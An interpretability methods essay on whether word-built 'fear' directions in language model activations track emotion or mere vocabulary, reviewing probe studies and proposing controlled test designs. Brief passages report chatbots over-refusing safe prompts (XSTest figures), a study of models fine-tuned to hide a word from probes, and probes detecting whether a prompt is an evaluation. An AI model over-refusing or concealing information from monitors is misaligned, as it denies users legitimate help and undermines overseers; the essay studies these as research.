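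Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested short stories about characters feeling one of twelve emotions. A language model wrote the stories under a prompt, taken from Anthropic's work on emotion vectors, that forbids naming the emotion or using a direct synonym. The collection leaves out 493 of the 1,300 generated texts, nearly all because they named an emotion. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of each story's words, using the older static embeddings word2vec, GloVe and fastText.

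For each emotion, Barenholtz then took the vector of its name, subtracted the average vector of the other eleven names, and removed the main directions along which neutral dialogues vary. The result is a seed-word direction with a single seed, except for the table it comes from. It separated each emotion's stories from the others with an average AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80, depending on the embedding, without any language model having processed the stories. Directions made from the stories' own word averages reached 0.84 to 0.88 on new topics.

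A fear direction that scores 0.78 on stories like these may therefore be picking up no more than a one-word direction in word2vec can. This also holds for text that wasn't written to order. Barenholtz built directions from labelled Reddit comments covering 27 emotions, and dropping the comments that contained an emotion word or a synonym, about a quarter of the total, lowered the average AUROC by only about 0.01.

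Averaged word vectors can also pick up information in the words that simpler checks miss. Barenholtz reanalysed a study that used sentences such as "The knife slices into my finger" to find a "pain" direction in 25 language models. An independent review had tried simple word-based baselines, which scored at best 0.73 on the main set, and concluded that vocabulary didn't explain the result. On the same sentences, averaged word vectors scored 0.85 to 0.88 and the language models 0.91 to 1.00. Averaged word vectors therefore closed about half of the models' apparent lead over the simpler baselines.

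Ideally, the comparison should use the model's own embedding table, as Hollowell did by averaging Gemma's embedding rows. Barenholtz did this for a different property, the location of places. For Llama 2 7B, probes trained on the averaged embedding rows of each place name explained 53% of the variation in latitude and 60% in longitude, while probes at layer 24 explained 88% of each.

Some texts are harder than others to classify by averaging word vectors. In the pain study, every model separated pain from intense positive experiences, while static vectors scored only 0.66 to 0.71. The equivalent test for fear would be to separate it from the thrill of a roller coaster. Barenholtz also points to scenarios that change one quantity and almost nothing else. A hiker has much more reason to fear a bear two metres away than one two kilometres away, although the sentences describing the two situations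 can differ by a single word.

Another option is to keep only the pairs where the neutral twin's baseline score is at least as high as the fearful text's. In that subset, vocabulary as measured by d does not favor the fearful texts, so if a direction still ranks them higher, the layers must be contributing to the ranking.

### A ready-made set

Keeman's test set, AIPsy-Affect, comes closest to this design. It contains 192 short third-person vignettes without keywords, four for each combination of eight emotions and six kinds of situation. The situations include financial betrayal, medical failure and inheritance. Each vignette has a neutral twin, and the set also includes 48 milder emotional scenes and 48 vivid neutral passages.

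In one rage vignette, a father finds that someone has emptied his daughter's college fund. His brother's signature is on the withdrawal form, and the brother had recently urged him to save more for her. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by four percent, the brother co-signed the original account, and the father updates a spreadsheet. The two texts are 82 and 81 words long and share the same characters, setting and most objects.

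Keeman banned each target emotion's name, close synonyms, word variants and phrases such as "lost his temper", then checked the texts with three tools. VADER, which rates how positive or negative a text is mostly by adding up values for its words, separated the emotional vignettes from their neutral twins. Keeman found no emotion names among the 441 strongly positive or negative words it detected in the keyword-free texts, only words such as "wrong", "death" and "approved". Counted with the NRC lexicon, which lists about 14,000 words by emotion, the emotional vignettes had slightly fewer emotion words than the neutral ones. A small language model trained to classify emotions rated the emotional vignettes as more emotional than their twins, but it identified the right emotion only 5.2% of the time, compared with 82.5% on texts that name their emotion.

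Keeman concludes that the emotion is in the situation and that methods relying on emotion keywords can't recover it. The test statistics support a narrower claim. Dividing each one by the number of possible pairs, 192 × 192, gives an AUROC of 0.69 for VADER (with the emotional texts scoring as more negative) and 0.73 for the trained classifier. A tool based on word values therefore separated emotional from neutral texts almost as well as a model that takes context into account. Keeman points out that VADER got the emotions backwards, rating the amazement vignettes as negative and the rage vignettes as slightly positive. That is a good reason to think vocabulary doesn't reveal *which* emotion is present, but it isn't evidence that vocabulary can't separate emotional texts from neutral ones.

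The 5.2% is below the 14.3% expected by chance with seven classes, so this classifier wasn't guessing at random. It tended to favour disgust, and on average it gave the vignettes only a 44% probability of being emotional, so it probably answered "neutral" for many of them. The result shows that this classifier depends on keywords, but a better reader could still tell the emotions apart.

A good score on AIPsy-Affect can refute the seed-token account of a seed-word direction, but it can't rule out the word-family account, because words like "death" and "died" may lie close to a fear direction in the embedding table. Keeman doesn't report an uncontextualised baseline, so anyone using the set should run one.

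The set also has only 24 vignettes about terror, its version of fear. With these and their 24 twins, an AUROC of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.89. Comparing each vignette with its own twin should narrow the interval somewhat. The other 168 emotional vignettes are also useful, because a fear direction should score terror above rage and grief.

Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote every vignette, and no panel of readers has confirmed which emotion each one conveys. A single writer may also have habits that differ between the emotional and neutral versions, and a trained probe could learn those differences. A seed-word direction is less vulnerable to this problem because it isn't trained on the texts.

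### What the probes had already seen

An earlier study, *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026), used the first version of this set, with 96 vignettes and 96 neutral twins, to test the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Linear probes separated emotional from neutral vignettes almost perfectly in all six models, reaching this level within the first 9% to 38% of the layers. Identifying the specific emotion was harder. The AUROC for this task was 1% to 7% lower on the vignettes than on 80 crowdsourced texts that contained emotion words, with the largest drops in the 1B models.

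Keeman concludes that these results "falsify the keyword-spotting hypothesis". That is fair for trained probes, because there were no emotion words for them to detect. Whether the results also apply to a direction fixed in advance depends on which texts each probe was trained on.

| Task | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC in the six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional or neutral | keyword-free | keyword-free | 0.999–1.000 |
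| Which of eight emotions | with emotion words | with emotion words | 0.999–1.000 |
| Which of eight emotions | keyword-free | keyword-free | 0.933–0.989 |
| Which of eight emotions | keyword-free | with emotion words | 0.924–0.961 |
| Which of eight emotions | with emotion words | keyword-free | 0.809–0.943 |

The near-perfect result comes from probes trained on other keyword-free vignettes by the same author. It shows that activations contain enough information to separate the two kinds of text, but not that a direction found another way, least of all from a table of word vectors, would capture it.

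Only the last row resembles a test of a seed-word direction, because its probes were trained on texts with emotion words and tested on texts without them. They did well, particularly in the larger models. Chance is 0.5 for AUROC; the 12.5% that Keeman gives applies to accuracy. The probes had two advantages over a seed-word direction, though. They were trained on activations from whole texts, and at a layer chosen because probes worked well there. Keeman didn't train the emotional-or-neutral probe on one kind of text and test it on the other, so there is no such figure for the simpler question of whether a text is emotional at all.

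The activations also suggest that a threshold set on texts that name the emotion may not work for keyword-free texts. A direction might rank keyword-free texts correctly among themselves but place nearly all of them below that threshold. In four of the six models, the activations clustered more by which collection a text came from than by its emotion. However, the two collections differ in more than emotion words, since one consists of crowdsourced accounts and the other of a psychologist's third-person scenes.

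Keeman tested whether the probes were responding to vivid writing. In the instruction-tuned 1B model, the emotional-or-neutral probe gave 24 vivid neutral passages an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional vignettes. At "layer 0" the average for the vivid passages was 0.32, and Keeman describes the probe there as in effect a word-count classifier. That can't be quite right if layer 0 means the raw token embeddings, because Keeman took every activation from the colon at the end of the prompt, and the colon's raw embedding is the same whatever the text. The scores differed between texts, so some information must already have reached the colon. The result therefore can't replace an uncontextualised baseline.

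In another experiment, Keeman copied activations from texts with emotion words into the model's processing of keyword-free texts and observed how the output changed, a method called activation patching. The patch succeeded in up to 7 of 8 pairs with the same emotion in the three models shown in detail, and in all 17 pairs with different emotions. Keeman infers that the patch carries a general signal that something emotional is happening, and that the model then identifies the correct emotion from the keyword-free text.

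This reading seems inconsistent with Keeman's definition of success, which is a shift in the model's answer towards the emotion of the *source* text. If a patch from a rage text moves the answer on a grief text towards rage, the patch has carried rage. Keeman's interpretation would make sense if success meant answering correctly for the target text. With so few pairs, the experiment provides little evidence either way.

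A cruder intervention is more suggestive. In the instruction-tuned 1B model, Keeman switched off the attention part of one layer at a time. For texts with emotion words, only one of the 16 layers mattered much to the model's accuracy in naming the emotion. For keyword-free texts, about a dozen did. If weak cues from single words were enough, one wouldn't expect the model to need so many steps to combine them. But the model was also less confident in its answers on these texts to begin with, and less confident answers are easier to change.

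### Whether a word supplies its own direction

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue on theoretical grounds in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that a direction taken from a word should work on texts that never use it. They call this the self-reference property. Under this property, the activation for the token "France" points in the direction that represents France in any text, including one that only mentions "the country of the Eiffel Tower".

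Saurez and colleagues begin their proof with the linear operations that pass information between parts of a transformer, such as multiplication by the unembedding table. Suppose one such operation can recover a feature in every context, so that a fixed vector w gives the feature's value as w·h, where h is the activation. If the feature has the same value in two contexts, their activations can differ only at right angles to w. Saurez and colleagues conclude that the information about the feature lies in a subspace that doesn't depend on the context, and that for a yes-or-no feature this subspace is a single direction, d. Since the word "France" expresses France as clearly as anything can, its activation must have a component along d. They conclude that the activation itself points along d.

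The premise assumes much of what a seed-word test is meant to find out. If one linear operation can recover fear from every context, including the footsteps passage, then a direction that tracks fear exists by assumption. What remains is whether the word "fear" points along it, and here the detailed proof is more modest than the theorem. It writes the word's activation as

h_word = λ_word d + η_word,

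where η_word is everything else the activation contains, at right angles to d. The theorem holds only approximately, and only if η_word is small.

Writing a text's activation the same way, and giving d length one, shows what happens if it isn't small:

h_word · h_text = λ_word λ_text + η_word · η_text.

The first term is fear in the word times fear in the text. The second is whatever else the word and the text share, such as vocabulary, register or the conventions of horror fiction. A lexical proxy would get its score from this second term. Averaging ten seeds shrinks the parts of η specific to single words but keeps the parts common to all ten.

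Saurez and colleagues passed each class name through the model and took the output of each attention head (one of the units that run attention in parallel within a layer). They subtracted the mean over the class names to get a direction for each name, then assigned each text to the name whose direction gave it the highest score. They did not train anything on labelled texts. Because these directions are hidden states from a forward pass rather than rows of the embedding or unembedding table, they avoid the problem of scoring activations in the middle of the model with a vector from one end.

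Saurez and colleagues first checked how often a class name's direction was closer to the average text of its own class than to those of other classes. They report that this held for 89.6% to 98.6% of the heads in Llama 3 8B. The figure caption instead gives 91.5% for countries, 97.6% for animals, 86.0% for cartoon characters and 89.6% for emotions, a range of 86.0% to 97.6%. This discrepancy is minor, and the bigger limitation is that a head counts as a success even if the direction is only slightly closer to its own class.

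Classification accuracy is more informative. In Llama 3 8B, it reached 84% for six classes of animals, 83% for five groups of countries and 52% for six emotions, where chance is 17%. The much smaller GPT-2 scored at chance on emotions. Each figure is for the single best head, and Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads. Choosing the best one inflates every figure, though it probably doesn't explain an accuracy of 84%.

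Many of the test texts don't resemble the Eiffel Tower example, although the paper describes them as implicit. According to the appendix, the country data consists of all the world's countries grouped by continent, and the animal data consists of species names grouped by class. Matching "Kenya" to Africa tests association between names, and Barenholtz's results show that static vectors already contain a good deal of geographic information.

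The emotion task is the most relevant one for fear, but it isn't free of keywords either. Saurez and colleagues took its sentences from a data set by Ghazi, Inkpen and Szpakowicz (2015), in *Emotion-stimulus data to accompany this paper*, which gives as an example a sentence about a man who is "quite happy" travelling by trolley. If many of the sentences name the emotion like this, 52% is a fairly poor result for directions built from the emotions' names.

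So the self-reference property is a reason to try a seed-word direction, but there is little evidence yet that one works for emotions on texts that don't name them. The method also suggests an improvement to the recipe, which is to pass each seed through the model and average the activations at layer 20. This gives a direction that belongs to layer 20 and still requires no labelled texts. Running both versions on the same keyword-free set would show how much of a poor score comes from using the table.

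### When a fear word comes next

A text without the seed words can still lead the model to predict them. A direction that tracks the model's next-word predictions could therefore beat both baselines on the footsteps passage just because the model predicts "terrified".

Some test designs make this more likely. The pain sentences that Barenholtz reanalysed all end with "I feel:", which invites the model to name a feeling. Keeman's prompts give two worked examples labelled with emotions, then the vignette, then "Answer:". The probes use the activation at that last colon, where the model is about to name an emotion. Dropping the worked examples made almost no difference in the one model where Keeman tried it, but the prompt presumably still asked for an emotion. The near-perfect probes at that colon may therefore have been partly detecting the answer the model was about to give.

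A model's activations can contain information about a concept even when the concept's word isn't a likely next token. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines models fine-tuned to hide a particular word, as in the game Taboo. In some conditions, probes identified the hidden word almost perfectly from activations averaged over the model's replies, even though the model's output scores didn't rank that word highly. However, each hidden word seems to have had its own fine-tuned model, so the probes may partly have learned to recognise which model the activations came from. The probes were also trained for the task, unlike a seed-word direction.

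To check a seed-word direction, one can record two numbers at every token position in the keyword-free texts and their neutral twins. One is the projection score. The other is the total probability that the next token is a fear word, or the first piece of one, using a list that covers the seeds, their variants and their synonyms. Then compare fearful and neutral texts only at positions where that probability is similar. Here is an invented example in which the direction fails:

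| | Fear word unlikely next | Fear word likely next | All positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearful texts | 0.11 (70% of positions) | 0.30 (30%) | 0.167 |
| Neutral twins | 0.10 (95% of positions) | 0.30 (5%) | 0.110 |

The fearful texts score about 50% higher than their twins overall, but almost the same at positions where a fear word is equally likely to come next. Nearly all of the difference arises because fearful texts have more positions where a fear word is likely to follow. A direction that tracks fear should still show a large gap in the "unlikely" column.

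Probability alone can miss part of the effect. After "on the empty", the next word is so likely to be "street" or something similar that every fear word has a tiny probability, yet the fear words' logits may still be higher than they would be in a neutral text. Repeating the comparison with the average logit of the fear words, minus the average over the vocabulary, could detect this difference. At the final layer, a direction built from the unembedding rows of those same words measures the same quantity, so the check can be informative only at earlier layers. A model may also be likely to produce a fear word several tokens later. Sampling a few dozen continuations of each passage and counting how many soon use a fear word would show how common that is.

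The check is strict because a model that represents the woman's fear will therefore assign fear words a higher probability, so matching texts on that probability can remove part of the effect of fear itself. If a gap between fearful and neutral texts remains after matching, the next-word account can't explain it. If the gap disappears, the direction may track the predicted words, or it may track a representation of fear that also makes those words likely.

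## Texts that contain the seed words without the concept

A direction can score well on frightening passages that contain no fear words and still respond to "dread" when it is just a crossword answer. Detecting this requires texts that contain the seed words but don't express the concept. Keeman's test sets contain none.

### Ways to use the word without the fear

The table lists several ways to write such texts and, for each, the accounts that predict a high score. A direction that tracks fear should score low on all of these texts.

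| Kind of text | Example | Accounts that predict a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | The answer to nine across was "dread". | seed-token, word-family |
| Another sense | Her toddler is a little terror at bath time. | seed-token, word-family |
| Name or title | The Cape Fear River flows past Wilmington. | seed-token, word-family |
| Denial | The vet wasn't frightened of the snarling dog. | seed-token, word-family, topic |
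| Alphabetical list | fealty, fear, feasible, feast | seed-token |
| List of synonyms | afraid, scared, frightened, terrified | seed-token, word-family, next-word |
| Insertion | Whisk the eggs, terror then fold in the flour. | seed-token, word-family |

Like the film catalogue in the earlier table, the denial keeps a frightening subject, so it can also catch a topic direction.

The two lists separate the words in a text from the words the model predicts next. The model probably predicts another word beginning with "fea" after "fealty, fear, feasible," and another fear word after "afraid, scared, frightened." A direction that follows next-word predictions should therefore score higher on the second list.

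One can distinguish the seed-token account from the word-family account by writing the same sentences with fear words that aren't seeds. If the seed word "dread" scores high in the crossword sentence and the non-seed word "spooky" scores low, the direction responds to the seed words and not to the whole family.

Names need an extra check. A direction built from lower-case rows might give "Fear" in "Cape Fear" a low score only because the word is capitalised.

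### Earlier test suites

Content moderation researchers have written texts like these for years. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 29 groups of test sentences for hate-speech classifiers. Eleven groups contain harmless sentences that differ as little as possible from hateful ones, including sentences that quote or deny a hateful statement and complaints about objects. At least four of the five annotators who labelled each sentence agreed with the intended label in 99.4% of cases.

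Three of the four classifiers got no more than 13% of the denials right. The fourth, a commercial product called SiftNinja, got 96% right, but only because it labeled nearly everything harmless. It also missed at least 90% of the sentences that openly expressed hatred of a group. Similarly, a fear direction that gives every text the same low score would pass a test made up only of texts that contain fear words without expressing fear, so the test should always include texts that express fear.

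A successor, *GPT-HateCheck* (2024), uses one language model to write the sentences and a second to check each one against statements such as "That text contains a negation." This makes large sets easier to produce, although the checking model may itself misread keywords.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to chatbots, using 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 22%. These results cover the replies of 2023 models, not their activations.

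*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) later used XSTest's safe prompts to test probes trained on activations to separate malicious requests from harmless ones. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts as malicious. Similar probes flagged only 5% to 21% of ordinary harmless instructions from a dataset they hadn't been trained on.

Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to trigger words, but another of their experiments suggests a second cause. They replaced the harmful content of malicious requests and kept the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When the researchers paraphrased the requests to change their form, the classifiers flagged at most 17%. XSTest's prompts are all short questions, so their form, rather than words like "kill", may cause some of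 its false alarms.

A seed-word direction can't learn the form of a text, but the texts used to test it can still differ in form. For instance, if the fearful texts are all stories and the texts full of fear words are all lists, a difference in scores might come from the form rather than from fear or fear words.

### Which tokens produce the score

A direction built from the embedding table starts with a high score at its seed tokens by construction. In the earlier example with ten fear seeds, that starting cosine is 0.61. In the early layers, a high score at "fear" in "Fear has four letters" therefore shows only that "fear" was on the seed list. A direction that tracks fear in later layers would also score high in the early ones.

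If a model has separate embedding and unembedding tables, a direction taken from the unembedding table is not guaranteed to score high at the seed token in early layers. Researchers therefore have to measure the layer where high scores begin.

Averaging a direction's scores over the whole text can hide whether it responds only at the seed word or also afterward. Suppose a text has 20 tokens, the ninth of which is a seed, and consider two hypothetical directions. The first scores 0.70 at the seed and 0.10 everywhere else. The second scores 0.10 before the seed and 0.15 from the seed onward. Both average 0.13, but the first responds only at the seed, while the second responds to something the model carries forward. Using the highest score instead of the average would make the first direction look far more sensitive to keywords, although its score returns to 0.10 at the next token.

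Three numbers are therefore worth reporting separately:

- the score at the seed tokens
- the average over the tokens after the first seed, without any later seeds
- the average over the whole text without the seed tokens

A seed word can't affect the tokens before it, so leaving them out gives a cleaner measure of its effect on the rest of the text. The whole-text average is still useful because it can be compared directly with the average for a text without keywords.

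Attention passes information about a seed word to later tokens, so leaving out the seed's position doesn't remove the word's influence as masking the word would. A raised score after the seed may mean that the model represents the text as being about fear, or only that later tokens carry information about the word. Comparing "Fear has four letters, and so does door" with a sentence that uses "fear" to describe someone who is afraid can help separate these explanations. If the scores after "fear" are equally high in both, the direction is probably tracking the word.

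In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) show that a probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which token positions it uses. They trained linear probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy on pairs of short texts with similar sentence structure. At the embedding layer of Llama 3 8B, where tokens carry no context, a probe that used only the last token was close to chance, as expected, since one word can't reveal the concept of a whole text. For ambition, a probe that used the average over all the tokens reached 87% accuracy at the same layer.

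They then wrote 50 stories per concept, each 32 sentences long, in which only two sentences expressed the concept. Averaged over the stories, the last-token probe's score for ambition at layer 13 rose above its threshold in those two sentences and fell below it afterwards. A probe applied to the running average of all activations so far did not show this pattern, because two sentences barely change the average over a long text.

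One could adapt these stories to test a seed-word direction. Sentence 5 might mention the Cape Fear River, and sentence 20 might show a character who is afraid, without using any fear words. The direction would peak at sentence 5 if it were a lexical proxy and at sentence 20 if it tracked fear. Because both sentences are in the same story, differences in style or subject between texts can't explain the result.

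Another check tests whether a score depends on only a few tokens. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) smooths a probe's scores by adding one tenth of each new token's score to nine tenths of the running score. A spike at a single token therefore raises the smoothed score by only a tenth of its height. If a probe misses many harmful texts after smoothing, it was relying on a few tokens, which the paper treats as a sign of keyword detection. The paper also reports that most of the probes it tested flagged harmless discussions of game strategy. But a spike can have other causes. For example, the last word of "She turned, and the pram was empty" makes the whole sentence frightening.

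### Injecting words into ordinary text

The most thorough published study using inserted words is *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026). It is about the features of sparse autoencoders, which are directions learned from activations. Other researchers had labelled some of these features "reasoning features" because they are more active on worked reasoning than on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues tested whether such features respond to reasoning or to the phrases that go with it.

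They ran the test in 22 configurations of model, layer, reasoning dataset and ranking method, using six open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. In each configuration they compared 1,000 excerpts of reasoning with 1,000 excerpts of general web text, each at most 64 tokens long. For each feature, they scored an excerpt by the feature's highest activation on any token. They then kept up to 100 features whose scores differed most between the two kinds of text. In most configurations they measured this difference with Cohen's d, which is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation.

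For each feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated it most on the reasoning texts and inserted three of them, about 5% of the length, into web excerpts. Other versions inserted pairs or triples of adjacent tokens, or added the words that usually come before them. They counted a feature as at least weakly "token-driven" if the most effective of the eight versions raised its activation by a Cohen's d of 0.2 or more.

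In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the features met this standard. The abstract gives that range for all 22 configurations, but the share was 43% in two configurations with Gemma 2 models, and 95% and 96% with two other ways of ranking the features.

The standard also includes small effects. If only large effects count (a Cohen's d of at least 0.8), the share is 23% to 66% in the main configurations and at most 8% in the Gemma 2 models, so these features depend on single tokens much more in some models than in others.

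The score is the highest activation at any token, including the inserted ones. The method chose those tokens because they activate the feature, so a rise there is unsurprising. Picking the best of eight versions could also produce false alarms, but this is a smaller concern because, with 500 excerpts in each group, chance alone would produce a d of 0.2 in fewer than one comparison in a thousand.

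Such a rise may not be a mistake. When a text starts with "Let's break this down", reasoning is a sensible prediction, because the model hasn't yet processed what follows. In the configuration where Ma and colleagues compared the versions, putting the tokens at the start of the excerpt worked best for 70% of the features.

That configuration, layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, also shows that a mean can mislead. Injection raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 found on reasoning text, but it raised the median only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. A few very active features probably account for most of the apparent match.

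Ma and colleagues used a different test for the features that injection barely affected. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a feature's top tokens and the texts that activated it most, and asked what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- texts without reasoning that should activate the feature, which counted if they exceeded half its highest activation on the reasoning samples
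- paraphrases that keep the reasoning but should not activate it, which counted if they stayed below 5% of that highest activation

The search for counterexamples ran for up to ten rounds, or until there were three valid ones of each kind. None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations or the 126 tested in the other eight configurations passed as a genuine reasoning feature.

One feature was active on an answer that begins "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers" and works out how many stickers a girl has left after giving away four of her seven. It was inactive on a paraphrase that does the same subtraction without "I", but strongly active on a text in which someone "comprehensively" stocks an office break room with coffee. Gemini concluded that the feature detects the word "I" together with words like "first" and "effectively".

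These counterexamples are good evidence that the features aren't pure detectors of reasoning. They are weaker evidence about how often the features are wrong, because Gemini was looking for failures and had up to 50 attempts at each kind. Some of the labels are also debatable. One "non-reasoning" text explains that to pack china securely, the writer needs to wrap the plates separately, which many readers would call practical reasoning. We also can't tell whether the procedure would recognise a genuine feature, because every feature failed. Running it on a feature that readers already agree is genuine would help show this.

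### What carries over to seed words

The percentages don't apply to seed-word directions, because Ma and colleagues chose features that separated two sets of texts, and phrases common in one set could affect that choice. A seed-word direction is fixed before anyone looks at a text.

Their explanation for the result doesn't apply to seed-word directions either. It depends on the sparsity penalty, which makes an autoencoder describe each activation with few features. Suppose the activation for a piece of reasoning has a component of length 1 for a recurring word such as "wait", and another of about length 1 spread over 100 directions, typically 0.1 in each. A penalty that shortens each part by 0.2, and removes any part shorter than that, keeps 80% of the length of the "wait" component but only about 1% of the squared length of the rest. The "wait" component survives because it is concentrated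 in one direction. Seed-word directions involve no such penalty, and if they favour words, it is because researchers built them from words.

The tests carry over with some changes. Injecting the seed words and taking the highest score would be nearly pointless for a direction from the embedding table. The useful measurement is the score at the other tokens. Injecting the tokens that score highest in real fearful texts is also useful, because they may include words that are not on the seed list.

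The thresholds also have to change. A sparse-autoencoder feature is zero on most tokens, so "half the highest activation" is a demanding threshold. A projection score is rarely exactly zero and can be negative, so it should be judged against the spread of scores on neutral texts.

The search for counterexamples may be the most useful part. Researchers could use a language model to examine the highest-scoring texts, guess which vocabulary the direction responds to, such as that of horror films, and write calm texts full of it. To estimate how often the direction fails, they should then score a new batch written to the same description and keep every text. Keeping only the texts that wrongly scored high would overstate the failure rate.

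### Crossing the word with the concept

Keyword-laden and keyword-free texts are more informative together. In a two-by-two design, each text either expresses fear or doesn't, and either contains a fear word or doesn't. The four versions should share a setting and be about the same length. Here is an example with invented average scores:

| | With a fear word | Without a fear word |
|---|---|---|
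| Fear | **0.42** The lights in the tunnel went out. Ines was terrified and couldn't move her legs. | **0.14** The lights in the tunnel went out. Ines pressed her back to the wall and couldn't move her legs. |
| No fear | **0.35** The lights in the tunnel went out, as they did every Friday. Ines went on spelling "terrified" for her son. | **0.10** The lights in the tunnel went out, as they did every Friday. Ines went on spelling "satisfied" for her son. |

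The keyword effect is the average difference that the fear word makes:

((0.42 − 0.14) + (0.35 − 0.10)) / 2 = 0.265.

The concept effect is the average difference that fear makes:

((0.42 − 0.35) + (0.14 − 0.10)) / 2 = 0.055.

This direction responds weakly to fear itself and almost five times as strongly to the word. On the graded standard, survival is only 0.125 and the fall is about 0.22.

An ordinary test that compares the average scores of fearful texts and other texts could miss this completely. Suppose 90% of the fearful texts in a collection contain a fear word, and 10% of the other texts do. The fearful texts then average 0.9 × 0.42 + 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.392, and the others average 0.1 × 0.35 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.125. Of the 0.267 gap, 0.212 comes from fearful texts containing fear words more often, and only 0.055 comes from fear itself.

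If the scores within each of the four groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the direction will almost always score the text where Ines spells "terrified" above the one where she is frozen against the wall. Its AUROC on this collection will still be about 0.95, which would please most researchers.

An imbalance of this kind is realistic, since the emotion collections in recent use, as Keeman points out, mark the emotion with words.

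Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, applied a two-by-two design to trained probes. The concept there was whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use, and the format of the prompt played the part of the keyword. Earlier studies had trained probes to separate benchmark questions from chat messages, which differ in both respects. Devbunova trained one probe in this way on Llama 3.1 8B and another on all four groups, then counted how often each called a prompt a test:

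| | Test, benchmark format | Test, casual format | Real use, benchmark format | Real use, casual format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on two groups | 98.8% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Probe trained on all four | 98.5% | 100% | 7.2% | 0% |

Format has an effect of about 97 percentage points on the first probe, and context has an effect of about 2. For the second probe, these figures are roughly reversed.

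The result for the first probe is convincing, but the second probe may simply have learned to recognise where the texts came from. The casual "tests" are all opening lines from a single dialogue benchmark, and the real-use prompts all come from one collection of chats.

Small flaws in one group can also change the outcome. Devbunova had a language model rewrite chat messages as benchmark questions, and some of the rewrites accidentally included an answer. The first probe classified 55% to 70% of the rewrites as tests, and 94% to 95% after Devbunova removed the answers. The fear test should likewise include a check that the four versions differ only in the word and the feeling.

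### When the two effects combine

The keyword and concept effects are averages, and they can hide how the word and the fear act together. The interaction term measures this. It is the effect of fear when the word is present minus its effect when the word is absent:

(0.42 − 0.35) − (0.14 − 0.10) = 0.03.

In the example, fear raises the score slightly more in texts that also name it. This might be because texts that name fear also express it more clearly, or because by the middle layers, the activation at "terrified" depends on whether someone in the text is terrified. Recalculating the interaction without the seed tokens would help separate these explanations.

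When the keyword and the concept interact strongly, their separate effects can be misleading. Suppose a direction averages 0.42 on texts that contain both a fear word and fear, and 0.10 in the other three cases. It responds only to fear words that express fear, yet its keyword and concept effects are both 0.16, which looks like an even mixture of the two. It scores low on "terrified" in a spelling lesson, so it isn't a simple lexical proxy. But it also scores low on the footsteps on the empty street, so it doesn't track fear across changes of wording. Researchers should therefore publish all four averages.

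Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. With 50 separate texts in each group and a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error is about 0.007 for each main effect and 0.014 for the interaction. An interaction of 0.03 would be about two standard errors from zero. Writing four matched versions of each text and comparing them within each set should reduce the error. The size of the interaction also depends on the scale, so it may change if one uses dot products instead of cosines.

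The design extends to more than two levels. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) varies how many sentences in a paragraph express a concept related to companies' environmental, social or governance record, and checks whether the score rises with that number. The directions in that study come from labelled texts. If every added sentence contains keywords, a direction that only tracks the number of keywords would also pass. A test for fear should therefore vary the number of frightening sentences and the number of fear words independently.

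### When inserted words make the text odd

Inserting the fear word "terror" into a recipe makes the text strange. The model's activations may change because the word is unexpected, and some of that change could lie along the fear direction. The score could therefore rise even if the word's meaning had no effect.

The control is to insert neutral words at the same places. They should match the seeds in length, frequency and part of speech, and the model should assign them about the same probability in that position. For example, "gravel" is about as out of place in a recipe as "terror". Suppose three inserted fear words raise the average score at the other tokens by 0.06, and three neutral words raise it by 0.05. Then only 0.01 of the rise depends on which words were inserted. Ma and colleagues insert tokens that already activate the feature in all eight of their versions, so their results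 don't separate the effect of those particular tokens from the effect of inserting any out-of-place word.

Inserting anger words as a third condition would show whether the direction responds to fear words in particular or to any emotional word.

The position of the seed words also matters. "Fear, panic, terror" at the start of a text can look like a heading or a set of tags, so a reader might reasonably expect something frightening to follow. In that case, a higher score on the next few tokens would not be a mistake. Seed words inserted in the middle of a sentence are less likely to create this expectation.

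Carefully written texts avoid most of this oddness. HateCheck's annotators could flag sentences as unrealistic, and they flagged only 23 of 3,901, none more than once. When the concept is fear, sentences that mention a seed word, use it in a name or deny the feeling can be just as natural. If these sentences raise the score about as much as inserted words do, the oddness of the inserted words doesn't explain the increase. If only the inserted words raise it, the direction may still work well on ordinary writing.

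## Comparing the direction with contrast-pair directions and trained probes

Another way to check a seed-word direction is to compare it with a direction built from texts labelled for the same concept. If ten fear words give nearly the same direction as hundreds of frightening passages, the words may have been enough to find the concept. But a direction built from texts can also track vocabulary, so the two may agree only because both track fear words.

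### What labelled texts add

A contrast-pair direction is the difference between two averages:

v = mean(h on texts that express fear) − mean(h on texts that do not),

where every h is an activation at the same layer. A linear probe learns a vector w and a constant a from the same activations. It turns the score into a probability,

p(fear) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + a))),

and training adjusts w and a until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible.

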